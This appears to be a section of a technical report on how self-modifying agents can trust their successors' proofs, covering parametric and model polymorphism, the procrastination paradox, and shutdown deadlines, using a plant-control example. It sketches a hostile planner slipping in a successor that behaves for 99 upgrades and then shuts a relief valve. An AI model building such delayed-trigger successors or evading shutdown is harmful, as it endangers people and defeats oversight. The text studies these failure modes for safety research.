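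Tκ can have a reflection principle for its own proofs only because it leaves open the possibility that κ is 0. Suppose the engineers, who know that κ can name a number above 0, added κ > 0 as an axiom and let □ refer to proofs in the enlarged theory. The condition on the reflection principle would then always hold, so the theory would have unconditional reflection for every sentence without κ, which Löb's theorem rules out for a consistent theory.

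The engineers still need an assumption from outside the theory. Tκ is consistent if T is, because setting κ to 0 makes all the new axioms trivial. But when κ is 0, "safe for the next κ steps" covers no steps, so this consistency doesn't protect the plant. To rule out a failure at step n, the engineers need Tκ to remain consistent when they add the axiom κ = n. By a calculation original to this report, that theory proves the same κ-free sentences as T with n rounds of uniform reflection. To conclude that the pressure limit always holds, the engineers must therefore assume that T stays consistent after any finite number of rounds. This follows if T's axioms are true, and the engineers need to assume it only once for the whole line of cores.

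### What the core cannot conclude

The engineers know that a theorem about κ holds for every number, but the core cannot infer this. For example, Tκ proves that no number up to κ codes a contradiction in T. If κ is 0, only the number 0 needs checking, and if κ is above 0, reflection shows that T is consistent. But Tκ cannot prove that no number codes a contradiction in T. Any theorem of Tκ that does not mention κ follows even when κ is 0, so T also proves it, and a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

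The core can therefore prove that an upgrade is safe for κ steps but not that it is safe forever. Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, pointed out in a discussion of the method that such an agent allows that its successors may be inconsistent after step κ. The agent can still approve them because its goal covers only the first κ steps.

This limits the goals that the engineers can choose. "The pressure stays below the limit" divides naturally into a requirement for each step, but "the pressure eventually returns to normal" does not. If the engineers replace the second goal with "the pressure returns to normal within κ steps", the core must prove a sentence that is true even when κ is 0, so the pressure must be normal already. They could instead require that at each of the next κ steps, no disturbance is more than 100 steps old. This works, but someone has to choose 100 in advance.

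Tκ also lacks reflectively coherent quantified belief, because by Weaver's theorem no consistent theory containing PA has it. If Tκ proves "for every x, Tκ proves φ(x)", and φ doesn't mention κ, Tκ can conclude only "if κ > 0, then φ(x) holds for every x". For the formula in Weaver's counterexample, this conclusion is only that Tκ is consistent if κ > 0.

A similar loss occurs when the core relies on a second machine that searches for Tκ-proofs. If this machine reports a proof that c is safe for the next κ steps, the core can infer only that c is safe for κ−1 steps. A successor starts later, which makes up for the missing step, but the second machine's proof concerns the same moment as the core's decision. An identical theorem prover outside the core is therefore worse than the core's own checker.

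The engineers could ask the assistant for a proof covering κ+1 steps, which would leave the core with the κ steps it needs. The core would also need a new acceptance clause here, since it would be acting on a report of a proof. If the assistant relied on a second assistant in the same way, the second would have to cover κ+2 steps. This remedy works for a fixed number of assistants but gives no general rule for trusting any machine that uses Tκ.

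### When mathematical strength decreases

The theory stays the same in every generation, but it is weak, as Fallenstein remarked in *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*. The first version there was slightly stronger than Tκ, since it could prove exactly what PA with one round of local reflection proves about ordinary numbers. Tκ proves only what T proves about them. For example, Tκ cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, though it can prove that if κ > 0, every Goodstein sequence ends.

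For the pressure limit, this conditional theorem is as useful as the full theorem, because the core has nothing to prove when κ is 0. For a goal that doesn't mention κ, such as "the maintenance routine always reopens the valve", the core needs the full theorem, which it doesn't have.

Fallenstein suggested adding the axioms κ > 1, κ > 2, κ > 3 and so on. The resulting theory is consistent because any single proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and a large enough value of κ satisfies those. The strengthened theory can prove whatever any finite number of rounds of reflection proves. However, the reflection axioms must still refer to proofs that don't use the added axioms, or Löb's theorem makes the theory inconsistent.

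Fallenstein's 2013 note is titled *Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism*. Bak's *On the Löbian obstacle* cites it in a critique of MIRI's assumptions. As the note's title indicates, the decrease occurs in one formalization of the idea. The following original calculation gives an example of such a decrease in the plant and shows where it stops.

Suppose that the core's proofs may assume κ > 10. The core then passes a command if Tκ proves "if κ > 10, the command is safe for the next κ steps". This rule is safe, because a command that is safe for every number of steps above 10 is also safe for fewer. But if a child uses the same rule, the parent knows after reflection only that the child's commands are safe for κ−1 steps if κ−1 is above 10. When κ is 11, the parent therefore knows nothing useful about the child, although its own rule covers that case.

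The parent can approve a child that assumes only κ > 9. That child can approve one that assumes κ > 8, and so on. Each generation loses one round of uniform reflection, so the proof-theoretic ordinals are ε₁₁, ε₁₀, ε₉, ...

The decrease stops at a core that assumes κ > 0. For a child with the same assumption, the only uncovered case is κ = 1. In that case the parent needs the pressure to be below the limit only at the next step, which it can check by simulation. From then on, every core can approve a copy of itself, whereas in the tower the line of approvals ended. The ordinal stays at ε₁, and all of these cores can prove Goodstein's theorem, since κ > 0 is enough to prove it.

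A core that started with all the axioms κ > 1, κ > 2 and so on would have to pick one of them for its child, just as a core using T+ω had to pick a level T+n.

The engineers can sometimes avoid even this temporary decrease by having the core check the first ten steps directly. A proof that assumes κ > 10 then becomes an ordinary proof in Tκ, because the check covers all other values of κ. This check is feasible for fixed valve settings, but often not for an upgrade, since the next ten steps may depend on proposals the planner has not made yet.

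### Ordinals and an oracle

Soares wrote up one of Fallenstein's stronger versions, in unpolished form, as *Fallenstein's Monster*. It is one of the proposals that let κ name an ordinal instead of a whole number. According to Soares, it can handle a goal of the kind "do this eventually, but choose the deadline later". An ordinal such as ω allows a later choice because the next value below it can be any whole number. The core could measure a disturbance before deciding how many steps the pressure should take to return to normal.

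Soares added that simply replacing whole numbers with ordinals gains little, because a descending sequence of ordinals is still finite. Some goals remain hard to express even in the stronger version, for reasons connected with the procrastination paradox, in which each agent leaves a task to its successor.

Another contributor to LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion took place, wanted to apply the method to agents that maximise expected utility. Fallenstein had doubted that the original argument would work for them. If utility depended only on the next κ steps and the agent knew nothing about κ, it could not prove useful bounds on its expected utility. The contributor therefore separated κ from time.

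In this variant, the core has an *oracle* that answers yes to every question of the form "is κ greater than n?". The core passes a command if the oracle has confirmed κ > n for some n, and Tκ proves "if κ > n, this command achieves the goal". The child's proofs must use κ+1 where the parent's use κ. When the parent applies reflection, κ+1 becomes κ again, so the child's guarantee concerns exactly the parent's goal. The goal no longer has to consist of requirements for successive steps, because the argument works for any goal.

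The drawback is that Tκ describes the oracle incorrectly. In Tκ, κ is some whole number, so the oracle must eventually answer no, and the core concludes that its line of equally strong successors will end. In fact the oracle never answers no, and the line continues. The contributor acknowledged the resemblance to Herreshoff's descending hierarchy. Neither version loses strength, and both are vulnerable to the procrastination paradox. The contributor saw one advantage in the oracle, which is that the designer does not have to choose an arbitrary unprovable sentence such as "ZF is consistent".

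Soares suspected that the oracle was the descending hierarchy in another form, with its answers serving as conditions that a core can prove one at a time but not all together. The contributor replied that the core never proves κ > n, but waits for the oracle's answer and then acts. This works as long as every successor uses the same physical device. If an upgrade replaced the device, the old core would need a reason to trust the new one, and the contributor claimed only that it could reach a finite level of confidence.

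The pressure stays within its limit despite the false picture. Suppose the pressure crossed the limit at step 500. By then the cores would have asked the oracle only finitely many questions, and all its answers would have been correct for some large enough value of κ. The pressure would therefore cross the limit for that value of κ too, but the theorem that justified the first command holds for every value of κ and rules this out. The same argument works for any goal whose failure would show up after finitely many steps.

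The contributor also tried to correct the false picture by letting κ name an ordinal. If κ could name ω or a larger ordinal, the core might prove that its line of successors is infinite. The contributor later noted in the post that the formalism was wrong. The proof that a parent can approve its child replaces κ with κ−1, but a limit ordinal such as ω has no ordinal just below it to serve as κ−1.

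## Goals without a deadline and the procrastination paradox

A core has to trust its successor's proofs enough to accept good upgrades, but if it trusts them too much, it can leave a necessary job to its successor, which leaves it to the next, so that the job never gets done. Yudkowsky described this danger in "The Procrastination Paradox", one of the workshop notes that MIRI announced in *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). In his example, an agent has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when.

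Suppose the plant's cooling line needs flushing once, and it doesn't matter when. At each step, the core in charge either flushes the line or waits. If it waits, a core of the same design takes over. Flushing interrupts production, so the engineers design each core to wait if it has verified a proof that a later core will flush the line, and to flush at once otherwise.

### A proof at every step and no flush

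Let F(n) be the sentence "some core flushes the line at step n or later". The core at step n uses the theory Tₙ and waits only if it has checked a Tₙ-proof of F(n+1). If each theory has uniform reflection for the next, as in Herreshoff's hierarchy, then Tₙ proves F(n+1).

1. Core n+1 either flushes the line or has checked a Tₙ₊₁-proof of F(n+2). Its source code shows this.
2. If it flushes the line, F(n+1) is true.
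3. If it has checked the proof, F(n+2) is true by the reflection axiom, and F(n+2) implies F(n+1).
4. So F(n+1) is true.

This proof is short and has the same form at every step, so the planner can always supply it. Every core therefore waits because it has a valid proof that a later core will flush the line, and no core ever flushes it.

The false step is line 3. Tₙ₊₁ proves F(n+2), but F(n+2) is false because no core flushes the cache line. So the axiom "if Tₙ₊₁ proves F(n+2), then F(n+2)" is also false. The proof in Tₙ is still logically valid, because it applies one of Tₙ's axioms correctly.

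A reader of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, an online post about a related system, called the step invalid because the argument is an induction without a base case. The missing base case explains why the axioms are false. Each core's reason for waiting depends on the next core, and no core in the chain flushes the line for a reason of its own. Herreshoff's theories do prove that a base case exists, but only because they also prove, falsely, that ZF is inconsistent.

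*Waterfall Truth Predicates* uses another endless chain, Yablo's paradox, to show that a related hierarchy is unsound. Each sentence in Yablo's infinite list states that all the later ones are false. If one were true, the next would be both false and true. So all of them are false, but that makes each one true.

### The obstacle as a protection

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, argued that the paradox arises even without formal proofs, because the informal reasoning needs only enough trust in a successor's conclusions. They also pointed out that the Löbian obstacle prevents the paradox. An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot complete line 3, so it has no proof that waiting is acceptable and presses the button. A solution that restores the missing trust may bring the paradox back.

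This protection depends on what the machine does when it has no proof. A Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a self-rewriting program, carries on unchanged unless it can prove that a rewrite would be better. Fallenstein and Soares argued that such a machine would have difficulty proving that any action beats carrying on, because it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, and an inconsistent machine might happen to approve the best action later. If the machine needed such a proof to press the button, too little trust would also leave the button unpressed. The plant's engineers avoid this by making the flush the default.

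### Which constructions are open to the paradox

A core that waits is right to do so if its theory proves no false sentence of the form F(n). These are Σ₁ sentences, because a simulation of the plant, the planner and the cores can confirm a flush when it happens. A Σ₁-sound theory therefore avoids the paradox, but a theory that is only consistent may not. The table compares the constructions, assuming the planner tries only the derivation above.

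| Theories the cores use | Can a core complete line 3? | When does the flush happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ZFC for every core | No | At once |
| A tower with seven rounds of uniform reflection | Yes, while rounds remain | After at most seven waits |
| Herreshoff's hierarchy | Yes, at every step | Never |
| The consistency hierarchy | No | At once |
| Parametric polymorphism | Only under the assumption κ > 0 | At once |
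| The oracle version | Yes, because the oracle confirms κ > 0 | Never |

The consistency hierarchy that Fallenstein described gives reflection only for Π₁ sentences, and F(n+2) is not Π₁. The theories in the hierarchy are also sound, so if one of them proved in some other way that a later core will flush the line, that proof would be correct.

A deadline lets these cores delegate safely. If the goal is a flush by step 1,000, a bounded computation can check each core's claim, and Π₁ reflection covers it. The core at step 1,000 can't wait, because a consistent theory does not prove that a flush after step 1,000 meets the deadline. Even if all the earlier cores wait, the flush happens at step 1,000.

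With parametric polymorphism, line 3 gives only "if κ > 0, then F(n+1)", but the rule requires F(n+1) itself. By an original calculation, a core whose proofs may assume κ > 10 could wait if its child's proofs assumed only κ > 9, and so on down to κ > 0. The cores could then wait eleven times before a core that assumed nothing about κ flushed the line.

The oracle version removes this limit because the oracle confirms the assumption κ > 0 at every step. According to the theory, the oracle must eventually answer no and end the delays, but the real oracle never does.

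The derivation also works for Pakhomov and Walsh's sequence, in which each theory proves the next Σ₁-sound. These theories are Σ₁-sound, so every F(n+1) they prove is true. The following inference is original to this report. If the planner supplied the proof at every step, no core would flush the line and F(n+1) would be false. So at some step the planner must fail to supply a proof that exists. The proofs that each theory can trust the next must eventually become too long for any planner with a time limit fixed in advance, whereas in Herreshoff's hierarchy they stay short.

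### Probabilities do not prevent it

A system that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, can fail in the same way. Fallenstein showed this in "Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic" (2014) for a system by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the paradox takes almost the same form in this system as in systems that rely on proofs.

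This argument is a reconstruction and may differ in detail from Fallenstein's. Suppose a core waits at step n if the system assigns F(n+1) a probability of at least 99 per cent, and otherwise flushes the line. Suppose also that the system is certain of this rule, and that whenever it assigns a sentence a probability below 99 per cent, it is certain that it does so.

1. If F(n+2) has a probability below 99 per cent, the system is certain of that fact. It is then certain that core n+1 flushes the line, so F(n+1) has probability 1.
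2. If F(n+2) has a probability of at least 99 per cent, so does F(n+1), because F(n+2) implies it.
3. In both cases F(n+1) has a probability of at least 99 per cent, so core n waits.

The same reasoning applies at every step. The system allows for a 1 per cent chance of error, but this allowance does not grow from one step to the next, so it is never large enough to make any core flush the line.

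*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes a milder failure, in which agents can delay forever but, unlike under the 99 per cent rule, don't have to. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. In the post, an agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1, and otherwise may do as it likes. Every consistent set of answers assigns probability 1 to some agent pressing the button. But the answers don't restrict whether any particular agent does so, and they remain consistent if none ever does.

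### "Never" goals and "eventually" goals

In *Proving Possibility Properties*, Leslie Lamport reviews a standard setting for such goals, in which a *behaviour* is an infinite sequence of states or events. Computer scientists call a "never" goal, such as "the pressure never exceeds the limit", a safety property. If a behaviour breaks it, it does so at some finite step, and nothing later can repair the failure. An "eventually" goal, such as "some core flushes the line", is a liveness property, because a flush can still follow any finite beginning without one.

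A core that only blocks unsafe commands can enforce only "never" goals. To keep the pressure down, it has to block any command that would lead to a violation, and shutting the plant down is always an acceptable alternative. But the goal of eventually flushing the line fails through infinitely many waits, each of which leaves a later flush possible, so the core has no particular command to block. Rejecting all commands would satisfy every "never" goal in the plant but would not flush the line. Something other than the blocking rule, such as the default action, has to do that.

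Herreshoff's cores never flush the line, but they still keep the pressure below its limit, because a finite simulation would refute a false theorem about the pressure. Such a simulation cannot refute the false theorem that a later core will flush the line.

### Shutdown needs a deadline

Some of a core's duties, such as the duty to shut down, require it to make something happen. The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the *shutdown problem* as that of designing artificial agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. If the duty to shut down required only that the plant stop at some time after the signal, each core could leave the shutdown to its successor.

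*The shutdown problem* describes a signal that makes the agent shut down immediately. A chemical plant may need time to cool, but the engineers can require it to be off within 100 steps of the signal. Any violation would be visible by the hundredth step, so the requirement is a "never" goal, and the core can prove that a successor meets it.

The deadline has to run from the original signal. If each successor started a new count of 100 steps, an upgrade every 99 steps could postpone the shutdown forever. The engineers also have to ensure that a safe shutdown always fits within the deadline. They can add another "never" goal, that the plant never enters a state from which the fixed shutdown routine needs more than 100 steps. The core then has to reject some commands long before anyone sends the signal.

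Requiring only that a shutdown always remain possible would be much weaker, since a possible shutdown may never happen. Lamport notes that linear-time temporal logic, which describes single behaviours, cannot express that something is always possible.

### Making late events matter less

The contributor who proposed the oracle version did not consider the paradox a severe problem, and saw the remedy as restricting the agent to *continuous* values. A value is continuous if, for any tolerance, there is a step after which nothing that happens can change it by more than that tolerance. Roughly, one can judge a history from a long enough beginning.

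The goal of flushing the line at some point breaks this condition. Give a history the value 1 if a flush happens and 0 if none does. A history whose first flush comes at step one million matches the history without a flush until then, but their values differ by 1, and this difference stays the same however late the flush comes. If a flush at step n is worth 1/2ⁿ instead, the difference shrinks towards 0 as n grows. Waiting one step then halves the value, so a sound core cannot prove that waiting is as good as flushing now.

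Fallenstein and Soares showed how this kind of discounting fits the consistency hierarchy. Let uₜ be the value, between 0 and 1, that an action yields at step t, and vₜ the value that the default action yields. Each step has a weight γₜ, and the weights have a finite sum. The claim that the action is at least as good as the default is equivalent to the following, for all N and M:

(γ₀u₀ + … + γ_N u_N) + (γ_{N+1} + γ_{N+2} + …) ≥ γ₀v₀ + … + γ_M v_M.

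The left side gives the action the highest possible value at every step after N, and the right side gives the default no value after step M. If a program can compute the values, the weights and the total weight as exact fractions, it can check the inequality for any N and M. The whole claim is then a Π₁ sentence, and each core can rely on its successor's proof of it.

Continuity excludes more than "eventually" goals. If the plant has finitely many possible states at each step, a continuous goal that is either met or not met must have a deadline by which the outcome is settled. This rules out "the pressure never exceeds the limit", unless the engineers give later violations less weight. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reports a similar suggestion by Fallenstein but expresses doubts about it, because continuity would require some time t such that a wonderful civilisation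 that lasts for t steps and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely.

The contributor asked only for *semicontinuity*, which avoids this difficulty. It forbids rewards that stay large however late they come but disappear if they never come, though it allows penalties of that kind. A civilisation that lasts forever can therefore be worth far more than one that dies after any finite time, and the pressure limit can apply forever without losing value. For goals that are either met or not met, semicontinuity allows exactly the "never" goals. It still excludes "flush the line at some time", so it removes the paradox by giving up the goal that caused it.

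Another reader of the post doubted that infinite delay could happen in practice, and thought it unreasonable to demand correct answers in infinite decision problems. The reply was that people immediately see that somebody has to press the button, so a formal system without this insight has not captured human reasoning. The plant will not run forever. If the core's theory includes a closing date, the last core before that date has to flush the line. But if the theory has no such date, the plant may close after 10,000 steps with its cores having proved 10,000 times that the line would be flushed later, without ever flushing it.

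## Model polymorphism in higher-order logic

*Model polymorphism* is closely related to Fallenstein's κ, but it leaves a universe of sets unspecified instead of a number. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, describes the idea. In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented it in the proof assistant HOL4, which brought it closer to working software than the other constructions that let a core trust proofs in its own logic.

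### Higher-order logic and its models

In higher-order logic (HOL), every object has a type. The basic types are the Booleans, true and false, and the *individuals*, about which HOL assumes only that there are infinitely many. For any two types, the functions from one to the other also form a type. Whole numbers, lists and programs are defined from these. HOL sentences can quantify over functions and properties as well as numbers, so HOL is much stronger than PA. For example, it can prove Goodstein's theorem, which PA cannot. HOL also has type variables, which stand for any type, so one definition of "list" works for both lists of numbers and lists of valve settings.

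A *model* of HOL assigns each type a non-empty set and each term an element of its type's set. It assigns the Booleans a set with two elements, and a function type the set of all functions between the sets assigned to its two component types. Defining what HOL sentences mean therefore requires a universe of sets large enough to contain all these sets.

Kumar and colleagues represented such a universe inside HOL4 by a type variable, called μ here, and a membership relation on it. They assumed the relation obeys the axioms of Zermelo's original set theory. Under these axioms, sets with the same members are equal, and one can form pairs, unions, power sets (the set of all subsets of a set) and any subset that a property picks out. They assumed separately that some set is infinite. They then defined HOL's terms as tree-like data and gave each term a meaning in μ. These definitions let them prove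 the soundness theorem, that HOL's rules preserve truth in every model.

They constructed a universe out of whole numbers to check that the axioms without infinity are consistent. In this universe, n is a member of m if the nth binary digit of m, counting from zero on the right, is 1. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, so its members are 0, 2 and 3. Every set in this universe is finite, so the universe cannot model all of HOL.

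### The large-cardinal assumption

Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, derived the set-theory axioms from a single assumption about the size of μ. They assumed that μ is *strongly inaccessible*, which has three parts:

- μ is uncountable, so there are too many elements to number them 0, 1, 2 and so on.
- μ is regular. If one combines fewer than μ sets, each smaller than μ, the result is still smaller than μ.
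- μ is a strong limit. If a set is smaller than μ, so is its power set.

The whole numbers satisfy the last two conditions, since a finite union of finite sets is finite and a finite set has finitely many subsets. A strongly inaccessible size is one that these operations cannot produce from smaller infinite sets, just as they cannot produce an infinite set from finite ones.

The universe comes from a coding much like the coding of finite sets by binary digits. If μ is strongly inaccessible, one can match its elements one to one with its subsets that have fewer than μ elements. Each element then codes a subset, and x counts as a member of y if x belongs to the subset y codes. Power sets exist because μ is a strong limit, unions exist because μ is regular, and an infinite set exists because μ is uncountable.

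This assumption is far stronger than a model of HOL requires, as Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledged. A universe that contains the whole numbers, their power set, the power set of that, and so on for every finite number of steps would be enough. ZFC proves that this smaller universe exists, and therefore that HOL is consistent. The assumption of a strongly inaccessible type goes beyond ZFC, because HOL with such a type proves ZFC consistent. Fallenstein and Kumar chose the stronger assumption because set theorists have studied it thoroughly, and deriving their axioms from it made them more confident that they had stated the axioms correctly.

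### One sentence in two logics

The construction uses HOL twice. *Outer HOL* is the logic in which HOL4 proves its theorems, and *inner HOL* is the copy that Kumar and colleagues defined as data inside outer HOL. "The pressure is below the limit at step 5" is a statement about the simulated plant in outer HOL, but a tree of symbols in inner HOL. The soundness theorem establishes only that if inner HOL proves the tree, the tree's meaning in μ is "true". Drawing a conclusion about the plant also requires a proof that the tree and the statement have the same meaning.

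Fallenstein and Kumar supplied this link with a function called *to_inner*, which sends each outer object to an element of μ that represents it. For any given type, the function must be one-to-one, and its values must be exactly the members of some set in μ. Any function that meets these conditions will do, so HOL's choice operator picks an arbitrary one. The function also attaches a label for the type, so objects of different types never share a representative. Booleans and functions need special treatment because the definition of a model already fixes what represents them.

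A program then takes any outer term and produces a *certificate theorem*, which states that the meaning of the inner copy equals to_inner of the outer original. It works upwards from the smallest parts of the term, using a general lemma to combine the certificates for a function f and an argument x into one for f(x). The program builds every certificate from HOL4's inference steps, so a bug could make it fail but could not make it produce a false theorem.

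At first a certificate depends on assumptions about the model, for instance that the inner constant "Suc" (the function that adds 1) represents the real one. To remove these assumptions, the program builds a suitable model by repeating every definition from the outer logic inside the inner one. It starts with the basic model from Kumar and colleagues and adjusts it at each definition. The defining property of each constant holds in outer HOL, so it also holds in the copy.

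According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the result, type variables caused the most important difficulty that had not shown up in the earlier theory. A constant such as "the empty list" has a separate instance for each of infinitely many types, so the program adjusts the model only for the finitely many instances that the given sentence uses. The labels on types keep those instances apart.

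### From "provable" to "true"

For any sentence φ that doesn't mention μ, the reflection principle now takes four steps.

1. Suppose that inner HOL proves φ.
2. By the soundness theorem, φ is true in every model of inner HOL, including the one constructed to match outer HOL.
3. By the certificate theorem, the truth value of φ in that model is the truth value of φ in outer HOL.
4. So φ is true.

The resulting HOL4 theorem is "if μ is strongly inaccessible and larger than the type of individuals, then if φ is provable, φ". Fallenstein and Kumar's program can produce this theorem even when φ is false, in which case the theorem shows that inner HOL does not prove φ. They also proved the uniform version, which the plant's core needs for line 3.

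As in the consistency theorem of Kumar and colleagues, the large universe is a condition of the theorem and not a new axiom.

The principle can't be used twice in a row. Inner HOL has only HOL's ordinary axioms, so a proof in it cannot assume a strongly inaccessible type and then reflect again. Putting the condition into φ itself, as "if μ is strongly inaccessible, then ψ", fails because φ would then mention μ, and the program would require μ to be larger than itself. If φ uses a different type variable ν, the condition becomes that both ν and μ are strongly inaccessible and μ is larger than ν. The inner proof may then assume one large cardinal, but the outer theorem needs two. In general, an inner proof that assumes n large cardinals needs n + 1 outside, so this is another tower in which each approval uses up a level.

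### Leaving the height open

Fallenstein and Kumar removed the fixed level by letting the number of large cardinals vary. They defined a *large-cardinal assumption*, LCA(t, μ), as follows.

- LCA(0, μ) means that μ is at least as large as the type of individuals.
- LCA(t+1, μ) means that μ is strongly inaccessible and has a strictly smaller subset for which LCA holds with t.

LCA(3, μ) thus describes three strongly inaccessible sizes, each contained in the next. In the principle below, Safe(t, v) can be any statement without type variables about a number t and a program v.

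For every program v, if inner HOL proves "for every t, LCA(t, μ) implies Safe(t, v)", then for every t, LCA(t+1, μ) implies Safe(t, v).

To prove it, suppose that LCA(t+1, μ) holds for some t. Then there is a model of inner HOL that contains a universe with t large cardinals. The inner theorem is true in this model and its condition holds there, so Safe(t, v) is true in the model. Safe(t, v) means the same outside the model, so it is true there too. The proof constructs a different model for each t, which is roughly what "model polymorphism" means. The same inner theorem applies to all of these models, much as a theorem of Tκ applies to every value of κ.

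As before, Löb's theorem causes no problem. Take the sentence "for every t, LCA(t, μ) is false". If it is provable, the principle implies only that LCA(t+1, μ) is false for every t. This leaves out LCA(0, μ), so the theory has not proved that the sentence is true whenever it is provable.

### Two generations of the core

Fallenstein and Kumar's example was an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. The plant fits the same pattern if its core sets the valves with a fixed routine, which the engineers verify directly, and uses proofs only to evaluate replacements. Safe(0, v) means that core v keeps the pressure below the limit for as long as it controls the plant. Safe(t+1, v) means that this is true and that Safe(t, w) holds for every core w that v might install.

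The acceptance rule is to install v only after checking a HOL proof of the sentence

for every t, if LCA(t, μ), then Safe(t, v).

Call this sentence OK(v). The engineers can prove OK(v₀) for the first core, v₀.

1. For t = 0, they need only that v₀'s valve routine is safe, which is ordinary program verification.
2. For a larger t, write t as s+1 and assume LCA(s+1, μ).
3. Suppose that v₀ installs some core v. Its rule guarantees that it has checked a proof of OK(v).
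4. The reflection principle, with s in place of t, gives "if LCA(s+1, μ), then Safe(s, v)". The assumption in line 2 supplies the condition, so Safe(s, v) is true.
5. This holds for any v that v₀ might install, so Safe(s+1, v₀) is true.

The conclusion has the form that the rule requires for a replacement. If the planner proposes a copy of v₀, or a better core with the same rule, it can carry out the same argument in inner HOL and submit that as the proof. Reflection uses up one large cardinal, but the replacement has one fewer future update to account for, so the two changes cancel. Because the rule doesn't specify a particular height, later cores can use it unchanged.

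Suppose that LCA(2, μ) holds and the system upgrades twice. Before v₀ installs v₁, it checks a proof of OK(v₁). There is a model of inner HOL in which LCA holds with t = 1, so Safe(1, v₁) is true. Before v₁ installs v₂, it checks a proof of OK(v₂). The smaller universe inside μ satisfies LCA with t = 1, so it provides a model in which LCA holds with t = 0, and Safe(0, v₂) is true. Core v₂ therefore keeps the pressure below the limit while it is in charge. A guarantee about a third upgrade would require LCA(3, μ), but the three cores would still be running the same program.

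Here t counts upgrades, not time steps, so a core that stays in charge for ten years uses up no upgrades. However, this depends on the fixed valve routine. A core that relied on HOL proofs to accept valve commands, as the plant's original core did with T, could not meet the condition for t = 0. Proving such a core safe would require proving HOL consistent, which LCA(0, μ) doesn't help with.

A small change to the rule removes this restriction. The change is original, though it follows from the published principle. The rule can instead require a proof of "for every t, if LCA(t+1, μ), then Safe(t, v)", which gives every core one large cardinal to spare. The five steps still work because each condition moves up by one. Each core can now use the spare cardinal to show that HOL's theorems about the valves are true. It could also approve a successor whose valve commands rely on proofs in ZFC, since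 one strongly inaccessible size is enough to prove ZFC consistent. If the second reactor's new axiom is a theorem of ZFC, the core can accept it without the engineers. More spare cardinals would let successors use even stronger theories, but the engineers have to fix the number at the start.

Fallenstein and Kumar also suggested using model polymorphism to build an extensible version of HOL, similar to Milawa. Milawa requires a new checker to be faithful, meaning that it proves only theorems the old checker could have proved. Their version would instead accept any checker whose theorems are provably true. They left open how the two approaches would compare in practice.

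Safe can also express goals such as flushing the cooling line, but the wording matters. If Safe(t, v) means that a flush happens after at most t replacements of v, then with t = 0, v has to flush the line itself, so no core can approve a successor that might leave the flush to a later core. If Safe(t, v) means only that a flush happens unless more than t replacements follow, the procrastination paradox returns, because an endless succession of cores that never flush the line satisfies the condition for every t.

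### An assumption that HOL cannot check

The main objection to this construction is that it shifts all the trust to a large-cardinal assumption. HOL4 can check every step from that assumption to the conclusion, but it cannot prove the assumption itself. Even ZFC cannot prove that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, or that assuming one is consistent, unless ZFC is inconsistent.

The full guarantee requires LCA(t, μ) to hold for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar noted that this follows in ZFC if there is a *Mahlo cardinal*, which they describe as a strongly inaccessible cardinal with as many strongly inaccessible cardinals up to it as it has elements. Every Mahlo cardinal has this property, but so do some smaller cardinals. Even this property is stronger than necessary, since one strongly inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many others below it is enough for the hierarchy. They called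 the Mahlo assumption "much stronger" than what it has to justify, but not unusual in set theory.

For the pressure limit, the engineers only have to assume that HOL together with LCA(n, μ) is consistent for each n, because a breach after n upgrades would show up in a finite simulation. No weaker system can prove this consistency either, but if the assumption is false, even a simple checker could confirm the contradiction once someone finds it.

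Suppose the assumption is wrong, and 99 nested large cardinals are consistent with HOL but 100 are not. HOL would prove that LCA(t, μ) is false for every t from 100 upwards, so OK(v) would place no constraint on those cases. A hostile planner could submit a core that counts its replacements, behaves well through the next 99, and then installs a program that shuts the relief valve, and the current core would accept it. The pressure would stay below the limit until that program was installed, so a contradiction high in the hierarchy wouldn't endanger the first upgrades.

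Every way of letting a core approve cores of its own kind has needed some outside assumption, so the objection applies beyond large cardinals. But the assumption needed here is much stronger than for faithful checkers or the κ version. It is hard to see why keeping a vessel below a pressure limit should depend on sets larger than any that ZFC can prove to exist.

The same argument would probably work with a hierarchy of smaller universes, each containing the one before, because a smaller universe is enough for a model of HOL. ZFC proves that such hierarchies exist for every finite height, so the engineers could rely on ZFC, which most mathematicians already accept. This suggestion is original to this report, and somebody would have to redo the reflection proofs in HOL4 to confirm it.

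Another option is to settle for a finite number of nested universes. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had anonymous experts review the HOL paper, and one of them suggested that agents could produce successors to any finite depth by repeatedly adding reflection axioms. Soares (2016) replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that finite approaches help "in a sense" but don't address the underlying problem. MIRI wanted to understand why the best available models of abstract reasoning cannot handle self-reference, and was not planning to choose a large enough depth and run such agents. The reply is reasonable for a research programme, but the plant's engineers do want to run the system. For them, a thousand nested universes would cover a thousand upgrades, probably more than the plant will ever need.

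### What exists as software

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented both reflection principles and the extension to model polymorphism in HOL4. Their program has about 1,800 lines, plus 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. It covers almost all of HOL, but it can't reflect sentences that mention μ, and it doesn't support axioms that a user adds without a definition, since these may be false. The self-replacing operating system was only an illustration. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers noted that the paper had no case study, and apparently no program inside HOL that could check the proofs a self-updating system would receive.

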